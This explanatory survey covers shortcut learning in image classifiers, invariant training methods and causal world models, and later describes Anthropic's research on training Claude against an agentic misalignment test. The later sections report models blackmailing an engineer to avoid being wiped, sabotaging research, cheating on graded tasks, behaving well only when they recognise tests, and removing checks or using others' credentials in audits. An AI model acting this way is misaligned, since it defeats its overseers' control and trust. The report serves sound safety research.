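*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces shortcuts to two origins. Some exist in the world, since water birds do appear in front of water more often than land birds. Others come from how people collected the data, for example if only the photographs of water birds carry a photographer's signature. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task, so the water would be the core feature if the task were to name the habitat. Models use shortcuts partly because training rewards right answers without specifying how to reach them, and the shortcut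 can be easier to learn or less noisy than the core feature.

### Cars, backgrounds and nearby objects

Most datasets for studying shortcuts contain only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, which contains two. The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck or van. The shortcuts are the background each car is pasted onto and another object placed to its right. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects include cows and horses.

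In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both cues match in 90.25% of the pictures, exactly one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. The training set has 8,000 pictures, according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), so only about 20 show a car with both cues wrong. In the test pictures, each cue matches half the time, so it gives no information about the car.

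The table shows ordinary accuracy (%), which weights each group of pictures by its share of the training data, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues are wrong.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
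| JTT, first model trained for two passes | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| GroupDRO, labels for the background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, labels for the object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, labels for both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

GroupDRO gives more training weight to groups of pictures with larger errors, so it needs labels that define the groups. With labels for the background only, the background gap shrank from about 15 points to 4, but the object gap grew from 11 to 27. With labels for the object only, the object gap shrank and the background gap grew. Li and colleagues ran four methods of this kind, each with labels for one cue at a time, and the gap for the unlabelled cue grew in all eight cases.

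JTT (Just Train Twice) doesn't need shortcut labels for training. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. Its effect depended on how long the first model trained. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. JTT therefore put its extra weight mainly on pictures with the wrong background, and the final model relied less on the background but more on the object. After two passes, the network used both cues about equally, at roughly 71%, and the outcome reversed. Of the twelve methods and settings without shortcut labels, nine widened at least one of the two single-cue gaps, although three of those did so by less than a point.

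The last column is more encouraging. Subtracting the gaps from ordinary accuracy shows that accuracy with both cues wrong rose in all eight single-label experiments, from about 29% to between 31% and 70%. The methods improved accuracy on the hardest kind of picture, even though they reduced it on another kind. With CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another, accuracy with both cues wrong instead fell to about 10%.

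### Watermarks on ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. When they added a similar watermark to every validation picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it became more likely to answer "carton". Zero-shot CLIP models lost only 4 to 5 points, but the watermark still raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. LAION, the web collection on which some of these models trained, also contains watermarked cartons.

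The trade-offs on ImageNet were mostly much smaller than on UrbanCars. Repainting the training pictures in artistic styles reduced reliance on texture, the cue behind many failures on renditions. The accuracy loss from altered texture shrank from 69.4 to 64.0 points, while the loss from watermarks grew from 25.4 to 25.9 and the loss from changed backgrounds from 5.2 to 5.7. Increases of half a point are weak evidence that removing one shortcut strengthened another. The watermark's effect on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the increase amounts to three pictures.

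A transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, with a new last layer fitted to ImageNet, lost 19.8 points on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, while a standard transformer of the same design lost 50.4. But the pretrained model lost 10.4 points when backgrounds changed, compared with 5.4 for the standard one. A developer who tested only on renditions would have seen a large gain in robustness and missed the greater sensitivity to backgrounds.

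In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the cues also differ in strength. They trained transformers on pictures with backgrounds, watermarks or both. After a shift, models that could use only backgrounds did worst, models that could use only watermarks did best, and models that could use both fell in between. They infer that a developer who does not know which cue is stronger may remove the weaker one and leave the model relying on the stronger one.

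Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble avoids the trade-off on UrbanCars. It gives one shared network several final layers, each trained on pictures with one cue altered, such as swapped backgrounds. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture shows and weights the layers accordingly. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but the developer has to know in advance which shortcuts exist.

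### A rule for which groups get better or worse

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives the Whac-A-Mole effect from a simple linear model. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature has a fixed size m and a sign that may or may not match the label. The core feature's sign matches with probability p and shortcut j's with probability ρⱼ, both above one half. The features are independent given the label.

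A feature that agrees with the label with probability q shifts the odds towards the label it points to by a fixed amount. On a logarithmic scale, this amount is

λ(q) = ln( q / (1 − q) ).

A feature that is right 95% of the time has λ = ln 19 ≈ 2.9, and one that is right half the time has λ = 0. Because the features are independent given the label, these amounts add up:

ln[ P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = −1 | x) ] = Σ (x_f / m_f) · λ(p_f),

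where the sum runs over all features f, and p_f is the probability that f agrees with the label. Logistic regression fits a weighted sum of exactly this form, so with unlimited data it learns these weights. Call λ(p_f) the strength of the feature.

Suppose the developer now trains against shortcut j by editing every training example so that the shortcut's sign is random. The shortcut then agrees with the label half the time, its strength becomes zero, and the model ignores it. The other features agree with the label as often as before, so their weights stay the same. For a group of examples whose core feature points to the right label, the score is therefore

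score = core strength + strengths of untreated shortcuts that agree with the label − strengths of untreated shortcuts that disagree.

The model classifies the group correctly if the score is above zero.

For example, suppose the core has strength 1, shortcut A has strength 3 and shortcut B has strength 1.5, so they are right about 73%, 95% and 82% of the time. The table shows each group's score at three stages of training. A reversed shortcut is one that points to the wrong label.

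| Group | No shortcut treated | A treated | A and B treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| A reversed | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| B reversed | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both reversed | −3.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Training the model to ignore A corrects its errors on the group with A reversed but causes errors on the group with B reversed. In that second group, A agreed with the label and helped the core feature outweigh B, which the core feature is too weak to do alone. In general, training a model to ignore a shortcut lowers the score of any group where the shortcut agrees with the label, by an amount equal to the shortcut's strength. The group goes from right to wrong if its score was positive but no larger than that strength.

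Treating more shortcuts can only raise the lowest score. That score always belongs to the group in which every untreated shortcut points the wrong way, and it equals the core strength minus the sum of the untreated strengths. Treating another shortcut removes a term from that sum. In the example, the lowest score rises from −3.5 to −0.5 to 1. Training against A helps with the shift that reverses A and hurts with the shift that reverses B, but the model's *worst-group accuracy*, its accuracy on the group where it does worst, never falls.

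The rule also implies that a developer need not address every shortcut, as long as the core outweighs the ones that remain. If B had strength 0.8 instead of 1.5, training against A alone would leave a lowest score of 0.2, and the model would classify every group correctly.

### When the core feature is perfect

Shortcuts can matter even when the core feature is reliable, which it is not in this example. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits that it could classify perfectly from the digit alone. They added to each input a number that stood for a background colour and agreed with the label in most training examples. When they tested the classifier on digits whose colour always pointed to the wrong class, accuracy fell as the training correlation got stronger. They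 trace the failure to two kinds of imbalance that the correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical.

Alavi covers a related case, in which the core feature and the untreated shortcuts all predict the label perfectly in training. Gradient descent then gradually approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, and this classifier uses every feature that helps separate them. The same additive rule applies, but a feature's strength is the square of its size.

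A model can therefore do perfectly on each of two shifts separately and still fail when they are combined. Suppose the core feature has strength 1 and each of two shortcuts has strength 0.8. With one shortcut reversed, the score is 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1, so the model gets everything right. With both reversed, the score is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it gets everything wrong.

### Tests with deep networks

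To test the rule beyond linear models, Alavi trained ResNet-18 networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0% on its worst group.

Alavi trained networks against all 16 possible subsets of the shortcuts, with five random seeds each, and measured how treating each additional shortcut changed accuracy on each of the 16 groups. Of the 512 changes, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those were in the direction the rule predicts. When the newly treated shortcut had pointed to the right label and an untreated one pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. Treating all four shortcuts raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.9%, close to the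 roughly 73% these networks can reach using the animal alone.

Alavi tested transfer most directly by adding four more shortcuts and training only against the original four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on the 15 groups in which only the new shortcuts were misleading. Eleven of these groups got significantly worse and none got better. Robustness to four shortcuts thus gave no protection against the other four, even though all eight were simple visual marks on the same pictures.

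The effect was smaller with real photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark, then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy (%) on three groups. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across all the groups.

| Training | Only background reversed | Only watermark reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
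| Against the background | | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Against the watermark | 86.2 | | 85.8 |
| Against both | | | 98.2 |

Training against the background lowered accuracy by about 4 points on pictures with only the watermark reversed, and training against the watermark lowered it by about 6 on pictures with only the background reversed. Both interventions greatly improved accuracy on the worst group. A pretrained network has better core features to rely on than one trained from scratch, which may be why its accuracy fell less.

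Alavi used the separate layers of the UrbanCars dataset to swap backgrounds and objects exactly. Training on these edits raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. When image-generating models made the edits instead, it reached only 72.0%. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, where networks use gender as a shortcut for hair colour, generated edits did not help.

### What the linear rule leaves out

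The worst-case guarantee requires edits that completely randomize a shortcut and change nothing else. CutMix does not do that, so its poor result on UrbanCars does not contradict the guarantee. When Alavi edited half of the training examples in a simulation, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the model still gave the treated shortcuts some weight.

Edits can also damage the core feature, as when a program that replaces the background also changes the bird. Let δ be the share of training examples with such damage, and R the total strength of the untreated shortcuts. In the linear model, every group stays correct only if δ is below

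δ* = ( p − σ(R) ) / ( 2p − 1 ), with σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)).

With a core strength of 1 (p ≈ 0.73), the limit is 0.5 if no shortcuts are left and about 0.24 if shortcuts with a total strength of 0.5 remain. The bird photographs were more sensitive. With training against the background alone, damage to 5% of the examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a limit of 10% for this case, and found only afterwards that accounting for the unequal class sizes gives 3%.

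The model also wrongly predicted that treating another shortcut would not affect groups whose reversed shortcuts had all been treated. In the cat and dog experiment, these groups lost 8.5 points on average. The network had misjudged the animal itself in these pictures, and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting its answer. The rule as stated covers only examples whose core feature is intact. Real shortcuts may also depend on one another, unlike those in the model.

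A deeper difficulty is knowing which feature is the core. Suppose two features in a training set both agree with the label most of the time. Alavi shows that on examples where the two disagree, a classifier's accuracy if one feature is the core and its accuracy if the other is the core always add up to 100%, so no training method can do well in both cases. This is an extreme form of underspecification, because the training data fit both cases equally well.

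### How many training distributions are enough

Data from several distributions can help distinguish reliable cues from misleading ones. Suppose an animal's shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in photographs from two countries, while grass in the background agrees with the label "cow" 95% of the time in one country and 80% in the other. The best weight for shape is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in both countries, but the best weight for grass is 2.9 in one and 1.4 in the other. A method that accepts only features whose best weights are the same everywhere would keep shape and drop grass.

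*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a training method from 2019, tries to do this with features that the model learns for itself. Let Φ be the part of the model that turns an input into features, β the weights on those features, and Rᵉ the average loss on distribution e. With E training distributions, IRM looks for

min over Φ and β of (1/E) Σₑ Rᵉ(Φ, β), provided that β minimises Rᵉ(Φ, ·) for every e.

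The same weights must be the best ones for each distribution separately. This condition is hard to compute, so in practice developers add a penalty, λ‖∇_β Rᵉ(Φ, β)‖², where λ now sets the penalty's size. The penalty is zero when the weights β are already best for distribution e, at least when the loss is convex in β, meaning it has no separate valleys.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training distributions (E) IRM needs to avoid relying on shortcuts. In their model, each example has core features, whose distribution given the label never changes, and dₑ shortcut features, whose averages and spread differ between distributions. All the features are normally distributed, and the input is a function of them. If that function is linear, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only the core features when E > dₑ, but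 uses shortcuts when E ≤ dₑ.

In an invented example, two shortcuts average 3 and 1 for positive examples in Spain, and 1 and 2 in Norway, with the opposite signs for negative examples and the same amount of noise everywhere. Neither shortcut is stable by itself. But the first plus twice the second averages 3 + 2 = 5 in Spain and 1 + 4 = 5 in Norway. This combination looks as stable as a core feature, so IRM uses both, because the extra information lowers the training loss. Data from France, where the shortcuts average 2 and 2, would show that the combination is unstable, since it averages 6 there. No other combination of the two shortcuts has the same average in all three countries.

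Each new distribution thus rules out one more way of combining shortcuts. Images may have thousands of features that vary with the setting, but datasets rarely have more than a handful of sources. The result also assumes that data is unlimited and that every example is labeled with its distribution.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even E > dₑ is not enough if the function is not linear. They construct a model that uses core features for inputs close to the training distributions and shortcuts for everything else. Almost no training examples fall in the second region, so the IRM penalty is close to zero and the model behaves almost identically to an ideal one during training. On a distribution far enough from the training data, it behaves like an ordinary model, and it gets nearly every answer wrong if the correlation between shortcuts and labels is reversed there. The construction proves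 that IRM's objective cannot rule out such a model, but not that training would find one. IRM would be safe if the training distributions covered roughly the whole range of possible distributions, but then ordinary training should work equally well.

Adding more distributions would not fix every failure. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a family of problems in which two distributions are enough to determine which features are stable. A simplified version of invariant risk minimization can still choose the wrong features, because some unstable features pass its test for stability.

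### Invariant methods on real pictures

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM and other specialised methods with ordinary training. Their set of tests, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets and three ways of choosing each method's settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the settings.

The table compares the average accuracy (%) of IRM and ordinary training. Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour hints at the label, and the hint is more reliable in some sources than in others.

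| How the settings were chosen | Coloured MNIST, ordinary | Coloured MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training sources | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Leaving out one training source at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Data from the test source | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM had a large advantage only on Coloured MNIST, the kind of problem it was designed for, and only when its settings were chosen using test data. IRM might therefore be able to remove a shortcut if the developer can already measure its reversal, but these results give little reason to expect IRM to remove a shortcut the developer doesn't know about.

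DomainBed has limits as a test of shortcut removal. Like the benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues criticise, it may contain few shortcuts that reverse, since all its datasets except Coloured MNIST mostly vary the style of the pictures. Several datasets have only four sources, leaving three for training. By the linear threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, three would be enough for at most two shortcut features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether we should expect a network trained only on photographs to classify cartoons. Nagarajan and colleagues warn against taking DomainBed's result as a defence of ordinary training, since it may only mean that nobody has yet found a substantially better method.

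### Agents that can adapt to almost any change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that copes with a very large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the effect of changing one of them.

An agent's *regret* is how much worse it does, on average, than the best possible decision rule. The shifts in the theorem are *local interventions*, which change one variable in a way that does not depend on the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The theorem also includes random mixtures of these interventions. If an agent has zero regret under all of these shifts, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal structure and the probabilities of every variable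 that affects the outcome. If its regret is at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ.

The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. In an invented example, a doctor gains 1 point for treating a patient who has a disease, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for not treating. A share θ of patients have the disease. Suppose we tell the doctor that contamination has given each patient the disease with probability q, whether or not they already had it. The chance that a patient is ill becomes q + (1 − q)θ, and the best decision switches from not treating to treating when this passes 0.5. If the doctor switches at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625θ = 0.5, so the doctor's decisions imply a belief that θ = 0.2. A doctor with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch a little early or late, and the same calculation would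 give a θ between about 0.11 and 0.27.

Richens and Everitt extended this method to causal directions and to variables that the agent can't observe. They tested it on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and recovered approximate causal models from the decisions of imperfect agents.

The causal direction matters even for simple prediction. Suppose a model predicts an illness from a symptom, and a new hospital gives every patient a drug that removes the symptom. If the illness causes the symptom, the symptom's absence is no longer evidence about the illness, and the model should predict from how common the illness is. But if the feature causes the illness, as smoking causes lung disease, removing it lowers the risk. The training data can look the same in both cases, so a model that handles both kinds of change correctly must have got the causal direction from further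 data or built-in assumptions.

The converse also holds. Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any intervention on its variables, and for any goal that depends on them. Robustness to one very large set of shifts therefore does imply that the agent has the information needed for others, including shifts in what it has to achieve. That is the strongest theoretical support for the assumption, but its conditions are demanding:

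- The agent must cope with every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment, including the hidden ones.
- Its decision must not affect the part of the environment that determines the outcome. A classifier meets this condition, but a robot moving through a room does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the result extends to such cases, but have not proved it.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment's variables are distributed, since otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing anything about them.
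- A small set of finely balanced environments is excluded, in which a variable has no effect on the average outcome.

The agent is also told which shift has happened. This makes the result stronger, because coping with unannounced shifts requires at least as much knowledge. But the shifts do not include changes in which variables exist, or bias in which examples reach the agent.

Richens and Everitt's theorem does not apply to a classifier trained against misleading backgrounds in UrbanCars, because that classifier is robust to changes in only one variable. They expect agents robust to fewer shifts to still learn part of the causal model, but they give no rule for which part. A developer would need such a rule to predict which other shifts the agent can handle. Even when the theorem applies, it shows that someone could extract the causal model from the agent's decisions, not that the agent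 would use the model on a new task.

Later work finds that the kind of task also matters. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead need not learn how its actions change the environment. It can therefore do well on such short tasks while knowing nothing about the consequences that longer tasks depend on.

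## Training Claude on its own test scenarios and on different material

A language model can also tie good behaviour to a misleading cue. If nearly all its examples of good behaviour come from ordinary chats, it may behave well in chats but not as an *agent*, a system that acts through tools such as email or a code editor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, encountered this problem in 2025. Its researchers then tried two kinds of extra training, one on scenarios very similar to the test Claude had failed and the other on quite different conversations.

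### The agentic misalignment test

The test makes a model an agent in a fictional company, where it can reach its goal by doing something unethical. Researchers call such a scenario a *honeypot*. In one of the three scenarios, the model's goal is to serve American interests, and its job is to read and answer company email. It reads in the emails that the company is about to wipe it, and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. It can try to stop the wipe by blackmailing him. In the other two, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The score is how often the model takes the unethical option.

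In the blackmail scenario, models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning, in which the model concedes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but goes ahead because being shut down would end its ability to serve its goal.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour in the Claude 4 models. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have spread from training in other skills, or safety training might not have covered such situations. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. They suggest that in other situations the model fell back on its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses general text. On their account, it treated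 the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories often go, with an AI that turns on people.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in the research sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than "Claude". Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on the name. But it still misbehaved often as Claude, so the name change did not explain all of its misbehaviour.

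### Training on scenarios like the test

The first remedy was to train on scenarios that closely resembled the test. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of them. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is about to compete with another system for all the repair work in its region, and emails from staff suggest sabotaging the other system. Another model discarded every response in which the AI took the unethical option. The researchers then trained Sonnet 4 further on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million *tokens* (words and pieces of words).

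Every transcript showed an AI turning down a temptation much like those in the test, yet training on them reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, which rates answers during training, worked even worse. The researchers think this model was a poor judge of how an agent should behave.

Next, the researchers added instructions to the *system prompt* while Claude was writing the responses. The system prompt is text from a developer that a model receives before a conversation starts. The best version of the instructions told the model to be open about its uncertainty, to oppose deception, and to object loudly to rules it found unjust but leave the decision to people. The researchers deleted the instructions before training Sonnet 4 on the responses.

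The choices were the same as before, but the responses gave more attention to the ethics. Without the added instructions, the boat-repair AI wrote mostly about its rival's safety record, then refused in a sentence or two to sabotage the rival. With the instructions, an AI in another scenario said that changing performance data would be falsification, called the company's way of comparing systems inadequate, and planned to raise this through proper channels. Training on responses like these cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

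### Advising users on their own dilemmas

In the second kind of training data, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. For example, a cybersecurity specialist at a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The current rule requires approval for anything that might affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. But attackers now exploit the delay this causes. Claude declines to name a new threshold, since the choice depends on details of the grid and should involve its operators and managers. It suggests letting easily reversed measures run immediately and requiring approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

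Kutasov and colleagues made these conversations in six steps, using Claude throughout:

1. They described the problem to Claude (a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests) and showed it the constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and act. Claude listed the principles in the constitution that seemed relevant.
2. For each principle, Claude invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
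3. Claude drafted the system prompt and the user's message.
4. Claude rewrote these drafts to make them better and more natural. Real users, for instance, rarely introduce themselves by name or explain all the background.
5. Claude answered the user, with a relevant part of the constitution temporarily added to the system prompt.
6. A fresh copy of Claude read the conversation alongside that part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely.

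Training on 3 million tokens of this material reduced misbehaviour on the test to about 1%, the same level as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The researchers then left out one rewriting step at a time. The table shows the percentage of misbehaviour on the test after each kind of training.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good choices | 15 |
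| Test-like scenarios, responses with more ethical reasoning | 3 |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | 1 |
| Advice to users, all six steps | 1 |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the prompts | 2 |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the answers | 19 |

Rewriting the prompts made no clear difference, since the change from 1% to 2% was within the margin of error. Rewriting the answers accounted for nearly all the benefit. Without it, training on advice about ethical dilemmas left the model almost as likely to misbehave as before.

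This makes the advice dataset's success harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewrite for the test-like responses, which relied on the temporary instructions alone. When neither dataset had the rewrite, training on the test-like one gave far better test results (3% against 19%), though it was about ten times larger. Some of the advice dataset's advantage may therefore come from better answers and not from its different subject. To separate the two, one would have to rewrite the test-like responses in the same way and train on equal amounts of each.

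The advice conversations are also closer to the test than they look. The first step of the recipe described the failure that the test measures, even though a user asking about a power grid has little in common with an AI facing a wipe. The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets, using the test scenarios as a guide. This is a mild form of the selection problem that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in image research.

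### Whether the reasons matter

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice dataset works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. This reasoning is in the explanation that the user reads, since the researchers switched off the model's separate private reasoning in all of these datasets.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this idea on much smaller open models. They trained one to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it other questions, such as what gift to buy. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers to these. Stating the general rule at the start of each training answer, in a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, raised the share to 94.5%.

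However, much of the effect appeared even when no reason was given. In a control experiment, De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the rule with a neutral sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", and the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers to the new questions. Other filler sentences gave rates between 21.5% and 62.5%. They have no explanation for this. A result like the one with Claude could therefore come partly from features of the rewritten answers other than their ethical content, and similar controls would be needed to find out.

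Models were also trained on two more complex behaviours, concern for animals and arguing against being shut down. Each behaviour carried over to new situations more strongly when the training answers gave reasons specific to it than when they gave ordinary practical reasons. Arguing against being shut down is undesirable, so the method evidently works for bad behaviour as well as good.

### Results on a separate audit

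The best evidence about transfer in the Claude experiments comes from Anthropic's *automated alignment assessment*, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the three scenarios. A small audit by De la Fuente and Conmy illustrates how such assessments can work. An auditing model interacts with the tested model for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios, and a separate model then reads the transcript and rates the behaviour from 1 to 10. The auditor can respond to what the tested model does, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions.

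Kutasov and colleagues report that training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on the assessment. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the same result. The researchers assessed models trained on the smaller test-like set, the larger set, and the 3 million tokens of advice. The advice model did best on the overall measure of misbehaviour.

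Training on one narrow kind of scenario thus brought a large gain on that kind and little or none elsewhere, much as BiDAF learned to ignore distractors only at the end of a paragraph. The advice data produced transfer in the strict sense, because it improved results on both the test and the audit, neither of which consisted of advice to users.

Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only ones Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the released models differ in many other ways. By the time it trained the later models, Anthropic had also improved its other training data and rewards and begun training on documents about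 the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs.

### Tools that the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues also changed some of their chat training without making it resemble the test. This training used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out responses and is rewarded for good ones. In most of the original exercises, a user made a harmful request or tried a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the user's message and added *tool definitions*, short descriptions of functions the model can call, such as one for searching files. They also made the system prompts longer and more varied, and some described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help.

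The tools were useless for the task, and a person was always in the conversation, so the model never acted as an agent. Even so, misbehaviour on the test fell faster when the training included these altered exercises. The researchers call the improvement substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they report the experiment.

A likely reason is that the added text breaks a link between safe behaviour and the chat format. If a model refuses harmful requests only in training exercises without tools, nothing in its training shows that it should also refuse when tools are present, so the chat format becomes a shortcut. Adding tools to some exercises gives the model examples in which the format changes but the right behaviour doesn't. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the system prompts changed along with the tools, and either change might have produced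 the gain.

Earlier work had already found the gap between chats and agent tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks, so a developer who used only chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

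Bad habits can depend on such cues as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and, for example, refused to help a user plan a terrorist attack. The researchers could get it to help with such requests when the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible, so an audit that never mentioned grading would have found nothing unusual.

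### What a test measures after training on it

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on scenarios similar to a test's is risky even when it improves the test results, because the developer loses a way to detect misbehaviour while most of the misbehaviour remains.

Suppose two models misbehave in 2% and 10% of difficult situations in real use, and in 5% and 25% of test scenarios. The test exaggerates the problem but ranks the models correctly. The developer then trains both on similar scenarios until each misbehaves in 1% of the test scenarios, while their behaviour in real use stays the same. The test can no longer distinguish the models, and the worse one appears to have improved more.

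The researchers consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular jailbreak, where the training examples cover most of what the developer wants to fix. But they regard blackmail in the test as a sign of a much broader failure, and think training away the blackmail would probably leave that failure in place.

A low score can also mean that the model recognised the test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on alignment tests but roughly 8% after researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested.

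However, optimising for a test score does not always make it a poor guide to other tests, since the gains that Chen and colleagues reported carried over to a held-out benchmark and to audits. Their AI agents had to improve several benchmarks for the same failure at once, which may have ruled out fixes that worked on only one. The audits also tested for the same failure that the agents were trying to fix, whereas Anthropic's assessment covered many kinds of misbehaviour that the blackmail-style scenarios did not involve.

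Developers can instead keep looking for new failures. OpenAI gives auditing agents considerable computing power to vary tasks and environments and adapt each attempt to how the model responded to the last. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When an audit finds a failure that existing tests miss, OpenAI builds a fixed test for it and uses that to compare models and try remedies. The new test will also lose value if developers train on close copies of it, so they need to keep auditing.

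### Older models and one developer's audit

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or on the pretrained versions of these models. They chose these older models because both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its description of the test, so the description could not have been in their pretraining data. The training data of later models may include the scenarios, which would make a low score harder to interpret.

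The choice also limits what the results show about current models, which are much more capable and do longer tasks with less supervision. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They add that the methods would probably not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

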